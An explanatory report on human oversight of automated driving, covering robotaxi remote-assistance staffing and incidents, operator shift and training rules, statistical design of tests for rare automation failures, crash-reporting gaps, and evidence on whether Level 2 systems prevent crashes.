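When a remote operator only gives advice, the time she takes to think matters much more than the network delay. Waymo's one-way delay is typically about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to the Philippines, while an operator takes seconds to answer. In five seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 7 m. The car therefore has to check the scene again before acting on the advice, as Waymo and other companies say their cars do.

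### Joining a scene late

A remote operator has less information than someone in the car. She sees only what the cameras cover, on a flat screen that makes distances harder to judge, and can't feel the car brake or drift. She also joins after the event has begun, so she may see a stopped van without knowing whether it pulled up two seconds ago or has been there all morning.

A designer can help a remote operator who has just joined by replaying the last ten seconds and showing her a wide view before any close-up. Zoox's operators can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see its plan. Showing the plan saves time, but it may lead a busy operator to approve it without checking, an error of commission. None of the seven letters includes an error rate for operators' answers.

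A remote operator's wrong answer can make a car abandon a safe decision. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, but did not crash.

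Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Delay is an unlikely cause, because the car was standing still and the bus's signals were still on when the car passed. A missing licence also seems unlikely, since Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent answered, which may have made it look parked. This is a guess, because the NTSB's preliminary account gives no cause.

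The companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice. A car can do this when the advice conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But it requests help when it cannot confidently identify what it has detected, so it may have no basis for rejecting the answer. An answer that removes a precaution should therefore require more confirmation than one that keeps it. For example, the car could require two agents to agree before it passes a possible school bus.

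### Who calls for help

Waymo's remote agents respond to requests that a car sends when its software flags a situation as ambiguous. They don't monitor cars for signs of trouble, so a failure the car doesn't detect produces no request. Even when a car detects a problem, remote help may come too late. If the Uber car had requested help when it first detected the pedestrian, an agent would have had 5.6 seconds to join, understand the scene and respond.

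Tesla's passengers can ask remote staff for help, and police and firefighters can ring a Waymo hotline. Remote staff are also useful after a crash. According to the NTSB, when a Waymo hit a pupil in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

A company could pay people to watch its driverless cars continuously, but they would be doing a Level 2 driver's task with a poorer view, and probably for several cars at once. Driverless cars therefore need machine monitors to detect fast, silent failures, however large the remote team is.

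### When many cars call at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether this is enough depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. Markey's office says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

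Suppose that 300 cars each call once an hour and each call takes an agent one minute, on average. These calls would keep five agents busy all the time, but more agents are needed because calls arrive unevenly. The table uses Erlang C, a standard formula for call centres, which assumes that calls arrive independently and vary in length.

| Agents on duty | Cars per agent | Calls that have to wait | Average wait across all calls |
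|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 59% | 35 seconds |
| 7 | 43 | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 38 | 17% | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 30 | 4% | 0.4 seconds |

Larger teams cope better at the same ratio of cars to agents. With 3,000 cars and 60 agents, each agent still covers 50 cars, but the average wait falls from 35 seconds to less than one because at least one agent is more likely to be free. The ratio is therefore of little use unless the fleet size is also known.

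The formula stops working when one event makes many cars call at once. If a power cut triples the calls to 900 an hour and ten agents can handle only 600, the queue grows by five cars a minute. A car that calls after half an hour waits about 15 minutes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog and some delayed responses added to the congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was held up for 40 minutes.

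Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. More agents would have shortened the queue, but might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to move them in a particular order, which is hard for an agent who handles each car as a separate call.

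A company can plan for such surges by prioritising cars that are blocking a road and sending out fewer cars when the queue grows. Zoox says it reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers calls to another centre. Cars could also stop sending optional requests when the queue is long, though this would remove a check just when conditions are unusual.

Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of the company's 400,000 weekly trips. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reasonably argues that such a small team can't be driving the cars. But even a short answer from an agent can affect safety, as in Austin, where one sent a car past a school bus.

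### Rules for remote staff

Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' operations, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, delay and reporting. Narrower rules already exist. California sets training requirements, and Zoox must meet training and reporting conditions attached to a federal exemption for its vehicles.

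Chinese regulators used to require about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed this rule. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it could require too many staff for a large, capable fleet and too few for a small one during a power cut. Regulators could instead limit how long a car may wait for an operator to respond, and require companies to show that they can meet the limit when every car in a district requests help at once.

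### Shifts, crews and the authority to stop

Companies organise the work very differently. The table shows Uber's rules after the Tempe crash and four companies' arrangements for remote staff in early 2026.

| Company | Time on duty | Breaks | Checks and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber (safety drivers) | At most 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift | After 2 hours | Live attention monitoring; annual recertification |
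| Aurora | 12-hour shifts | Lunch and other breaks | Recorded sessions |
| May Mobility | About 7 hours of active work | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus lunch | Managers observe live work and review past sessions |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus lunch | Weekly audits of selected sessions |
| Waymo | Typically 9-hour shifts | Agents can log out when tired | Monthly coaching; recertification every six months |

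Remote advisers may tolerate longer shifts than safety drivers because calls break up the monotony, although a quiet night could still leave them with too little to do. A company should measure errors by hour of the shift before choosing 12-hour shifts over seven-hour ones. Even two hours is a long time for a safety driver to go without a break. Two qualified people in the car could swap seats every 20 or 30 minutes at a safe stopping place. But shorter shifts alone would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the driver had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

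A crew of two is a sensible minimum for new software, unfamiliar routes and night driving. The second person should mostly watch the road and record events when the car has stopped. Before cutting the crew to one, the company should show that a single driver catches enough errors. TechYes (2026) reports that most of Tesla's robotaxis still carried a safety driver in the front passenger seat in spring 2026. A safety driver in that seat has no pedals, so the company must provide another way to stop the car and make sure the driver practises using it.

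Audits should cover ordinary shifts as well as incidents. Live monitoring like Uber's, which sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, can catch a lapse as it happens. For remote staff, a company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue, as long as real calls take priority. This lets the company measure how often staff are wrong and helps staff stay familiar with rare cases, such as a school bus loading children.

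Performance measures can have side effects. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and agents who feel hurried may look less carefully. It also suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has had more training. This protects the public from a repeat but may discourage agents from reporting their own errors. Aurora's promise not to punish staff who report safety concerns or fatigue is more likely to reveal problems.

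Operators need refresher training because unused skills fade. The training should include varied failures, because repeating the same drill teaches people to expect one kind of problem. May Mobility turns poorly handled calls into simulations for its staff. Some exercises should include a plausible but unsafe plan from the car, so that operators practise refusing it.

Operators also need the authority to stop testing or service. After the crash, Uber let any employee request a suspension of testing, but cars can keep running while a request waits for a manager. A safety driver should be able to end her own trip without permission, and a supervisor on every shift should be able to stop the whole fleet or close a route. The company should write down in advance what triggers these stops, such as a queue that exceeds its limit or a dangerous error that recurs after a fix. In December 2025, Waymo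 recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. When its cars did so again in January, a supervisor with this authority could have kept them away from bus routes at pick-up times until engineers understood why.

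## Testing detection of failures that almost never happen

An assessor can surprise each participant only once. Drivers pay closer attention after seeing the car steer towards a barrier, as participants did after the one surprise in the Virginia study by Russell and colleagues. Suppose a trial gives each participant ten failures, and 30% miss the first but only 2% miss each later one. The average miss rate is 4.8%, less than a sixth of the 30% rate when drivers were surprised.

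Repeated trials are still a cheap first stage. If drivers often miss a failure they are expecting, surprised drivers are unlikely to do better, so the designer can reject the design without running a larger test. Passing this stage shows only that drivers can catch the failure when they are expecting it.

### A plan for testing one failure

If a design relies on a Level 2 driver to notice when the car drifts along an old lane marking, the participants in its tests should resemble the people who will buy the car. Russell and colleagues' drivers came from around one town and were aged 24 to 54, so the results may not hold for older drivers. The best participants are owners who have used the system for at least six months, because they have learned how far to trust it in ordinary traffic.

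Each participant should drive for at least half an hour without a fault before the failure. In a study by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers crashed after a drive of that length. Several drives on different days would be better, with the failure on the last day and at a different point for each participant.

The assessor should tell participants what a buyer would learn from the dealer and the manual, and nothing about a planned failure. An ethics committee has to approve this, and the assessor must explain it to participants afterwards. Participants should rate their trust before the failure so that the outcome can't influence their answers, using a questionnaire that also covers comfort and navigation.

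Each participant experiences only one failure, so every failure that depends on a person's response needs its own group of participants. Russell and colleagues split their 96 drivers by surprise, steering system and description, which left about 12 for each combination. That was reasonable for comparing averages, but even if all 12 drivers in a combination had responded in time, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 22%.

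A driver has detected the failure if she starts a suitable correction while it can still prevent harm. Touching the wheel is not enough. If a safety driver or another system has to rescue the car, the trial counts as a miss. Counting only crashes would have scored several drivers in Virginia as successes, even though they relied on the cruise control to slow the car.

The pass mark should be based on the number of uncorrected errors acceptable across the whole fleet. In the hypothetical fleet used earlier to weigh manual practice, 100,000 drivers each use the system for 200 hours a year and together encounter 400 dangerous errors. If all of these are drifts and the company can justify leaving no more than four uncorrected, drivers may miss at most 1%. The company should set this limit before the first trial, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose one that the results already meet.

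### How many people the test needs

If drivers miss a share p of failures, the chance that n surprised drivers all respond in time is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If all 30 people in a test catch the failure, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. To show that it is below 1%, the company needs to test 299 people and see no misses. If it can recruit only 30, it has to allow for a 10% miss rate, so it can stay within four uncorrected errors a year only by cutting the automation's errors from 400 a year to 40.

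A test that allows no misses will also reject many good designs. The table shows how allowing one or two misses changes both the number of people needed to show a miss rate below 1% and the chance that a good design passes.

| Misses allowed | People needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
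| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A design that is twice as good as the pass mark will therefore probably fail, even with 628 participants. The company needs either a much better design or a much larger trial. It can't just add participants one at a time until the results look good, because that gives a bad design many chances to pass.

When drivers do miss failures, the assessor should report the range of rates that fits the data. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The 95% interval is roughly 19% to 39%, so a cautious designer would plan for 39%.

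Small groups also make it hard to show that a safeguard has no effect. On the same test track, 9 of 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of 46 who were not. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer crashes with the requirement to 25 points more, so the requirement could still have a useful benefit, though not a very large one.

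### Reporting the slowest and most trusting drivers

An average miss rate depends on who took part. In the Swedish experiments, all 21 crashes involved the 46 high-trust drivers, so 46% of that group crashed. If high-trust drivers made up 90% of owners after a year of use, rather than the 61% in the experiments, the same behaviour would produce an overall crash rate of about 41%.

These drivers rated their trust afterwards, so the calculation is only an illustration. It still shows why an assessor should report results separately for people who trusted the system most before the failure, since a low average may only reflect a wary group of volunteers.

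Small test groups are also likely to miss the slowest response times. A group of 20 drivers has only an 18% chance of including anyone from the slowest 1%, while a group of 299 has a 95% chance. Test reports should include the slowest times and count people who never responded, since leaving out non-responders makes the average look faster.

### Simulators, test tracks and hidden drivers

No single setting combines real danger, realistic automation and full control over the failure.

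| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Repeats dangerous failures exactly | Nobody can get hurt, and the car's motion may feel wrong |
| Test track | Gives real steering and braking, with soft obstacles | Little traffic, and drivers know they are in a study |
| Hidden human driver | Imitates automation that doesn't exist yet | A person may drive, and fail, differently from software |
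| Road data | Covers experienced drivers who aren't expecting a test | Failures are rare and recordings may be missing |

In the hidden-driver method, known as "Wizard of Oz", a person secretly controls the car, often from the back seat, while the participant believes the software is driving. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) used this method on a test track. When a takeover request came shortly before the hazard was visible, people drove about as well as they did after a long period of manual driving.

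Earlier simulator studies had found that automation made people drive worse after a takeover. The test track may explain the difference, but Pipkorn thinks the timing of the request is a more likely reason. To check whether a simulator gives realistic results, an assessor therefore has to use the same failure, with the same timing, in the simulator and on the track. An affordable approach is to test a few dozen people on a track and several hundred in a simulator. If the track group does clearly worse, the simulator result can't count as a pass.

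Safety precautions can also hide the result of a test. The Virginia test car had a second steering wheel in the back for a safety driver. If the safety driver intervenes early, nobody learns whether the participant would have acted. Soft obstacles and wide run-off areas let the researchers wait longer before intervening.

### Staging harmless failures in everyday driving

Airports test screeners on rare threats with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or misses the weapon, she learns that it was a test. This technique, called threat image projection, measures each screener's miss rate at work. It also makes targets less rare, which should reduce misses.

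A car could do something similar by drifting slightly within its lane and recording whether the driver corrects it. With one staged drift every ten hours of driving, the 100,000 drivers in the earlier example would encounter a total of two million a year. That would measure the miss rate very precisely, though only for drivers who know that the car stages failures.

Staging errors is more dangerous in driving than in baggage screening because the car keeps moving while the driver decides what to do. A startled driver may swerve into the next lane or brake in front of a lorry. Suppose drivers miss half of the 400 real errors, causing 200 crashes a year, and staged drifts reduce this to 100. The staged drifts prevent more crashes than they cause only if fewer than one in 20,000 leads to a crash.

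The car also has to determine that the road is clear before it stages a drift, and it may get this wrong for the same reason it needs a driver. Each driver would also experience 20 staged drifts a year but only one real one every 250 years. She could reasonably conclude that every drift is a test and that the car will correct it if she doesn't.

A safer version leaves the car's motion alone. The display could briefly remove the mark from a vehicle that the car is still tracking, and ask the driver to press a button when she notices. Even this could distract her or make her brake for no reason, so a company should try it on a closed track first. It tests whether she checks the display, which is different from noticing a drift. The method is much easier to justify for remote operators, because a recorded scene can appear on their screens without affecting any vehicle.

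### Disengagements and near misses

After release, a company can look for failures that its tests missed. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, when a person takes over because of a fault or safety concern. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites research that found one crash for every 178 disengagements. But the paper also gives totals of over 160,000 disengagements and over 100 crash reports, which is closer to one crash for every 1,600. The ratio varies too much to predict crashes from disengagements.

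Disengagements don't reveal failures that nobody notices, so a company should also search its logs for dangerous moments in which nobody took over.

Hard braking is a common sign of a near miss, but it has a similar weakness. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, from the University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI), used data sent from cars with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Cars were less likely to slow at more than 2.6 m/s² with Super Cruise on than when people drove by hand or used only adaptive cruise control. This could mean the system avoids sudden conflicts, but hard-braking data also misses cases where a driver never sees a stopped car and so doesn't brake, as in both BlueCruise crashes. Near-miss searches should therefore include close approaches in which neither the car nor the driver reacted.

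### Missing recordings and late reports

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. The rule covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, deploy an airbag or leave a vehicle needing a tow. But makers can report only the crashes they know about.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data did not show whether an airbag had deployed. In Philadelphia, the car automatically called emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

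The crash recordings were also incomplete. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise computer saved no data about the crash, and the NTSB could not establish why. The data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the computer kept only the last two seconds, and its camera images were very low resolution. Investigators therefore couldn't fully assess how the vehicle ahead had moved before it swerved around the stopped cars. They also needed Ford's help to find out whether BlueCruise had been on in either crash.

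US rules don't require a car to record whether its automation was on. A 2024 change lengthened the required crash recording from 5 to 20 seconds but added nothing about automation. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such data. The EU requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to record when the system is available and when it is on, what alerts the driver received, and any faults. It also wants the cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes.

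Recordings used to study missed errors should also include what the car detected, the path it planned and where the driver was looking. Designers can add this data without waiting for a rule to require it. Each module should save its data as events occur, so that a failure at the moment of impact doesn't erase it.

### Why crash counts can't rank makers

Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford filed 35, and nine other makers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla is much better at finding out about crashes, so these figures don't show that its system is more dangerous. Data sent from the car was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports, while the NTSB's figures imply that the share for all other makers was about a quarter.

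Level 2 is also common in other makers' cars. Among 2023 models from nine large makers, excluding Tesla, 54% had lane centring. The NTSB concluded that crashes involving these makers' cars are probably under-reported, although it accepts that differences between the systems may explain some of the gap in reported crashes.

The other missing figure is how far people drive with each system on. Suppose maker A's cars crash 100 times in 100 million miles of Level 2 driving and maker B's crash 100 times in 20 million. If A learns of 90 crashes and B learns of ten, A will look nine times worse, although B's crash rate is five times as high.

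Crash reports on driverless cars take considerable work to compare fairly with human driving. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged that a human driver would probably have told the police about only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. The study does not measure the safety of Level 2 systems, but it shows that mileage data make such comparisons possible.

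### Does Level 2 prevent crashes?

The most careful published comparison is *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It used police reports from 17 US states and estimates of how far the vehicles had travelled. The table compares vehicles that had Level 2 with those that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. A ratio below 1 means the Level 2 vehicles crashed less often, and brackets give 95% intervals.

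| Vehicles and crash type | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting a vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The gap in favour of Rogues with the system was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use it, as on motorways, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. People who paid extra for Level 2 may drive more carefully, and a later abstract of *Convenience or safety system?* adds that Rogues with the system generally had better headlights. Emergency braking, by contrast, was associated with about half as many rear-end crashes on motorways.

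Cicchino found no convincing evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes, but this doesn't show that it has no effect. The study counted cars that had the system, whether or not it was on. In earlier research that Cicchino cites, Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8% to 20% of their motorway miles. If a system halved crashes while it was on and drivers used it for 20% of those miles, the overall rate would fall by just 10%. The BMW analysis could easily have missed a benefit of that size. At 20% use, it could also have missed an 85% increase in crashes while the system was on. The study also covered early, hands-on systems, so the results may not apply to newer hands-free ones.

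Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024), who work for the engineering consultancy Exponent, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They found that every statistically significant result in the crash studies they reviewed pointed to lower risk with Level 2. They also adjusted Tesla's published figures to compare motorway driving with and without Autopilot, and found fewer crashes with it.

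That is a fair reason not to assume that distracted drivers have already made Level 2 more dangerous overall. However, the Tesla calculation adjusts for road type but not for weather, traffic or driver age, and people tend to turn automation off when driving gets difficult. One favourable insurance result, for BMW, compared Level 2 cars with cars that also lacked other safety features. According to Cicchino, adding Level 2 to a BMW that already had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control did not reduce claims further.

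Newer studies have much more data but don't settle the question. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), by a partnership of NHTSA and carmakers, collected mileage for 8.6 million individual vehicles. It recorded which features each vehicle was built with, but not whether they were on during a crash. In May 2026, GM (2026) announced results for about 12 million of its vehicles, which showed fewer crashes with features such as emergency braking. The announcement gives no result for Super Cruise.

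In *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview current in December 2026, Mueller still says of partial automation that "we don't know if it improves safety". To find out, researchers need each automaker's crash counts and miles driven with the system on and off, separated by type of road. Even with those data, deaths are so rare that a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below one per 100 million miles.
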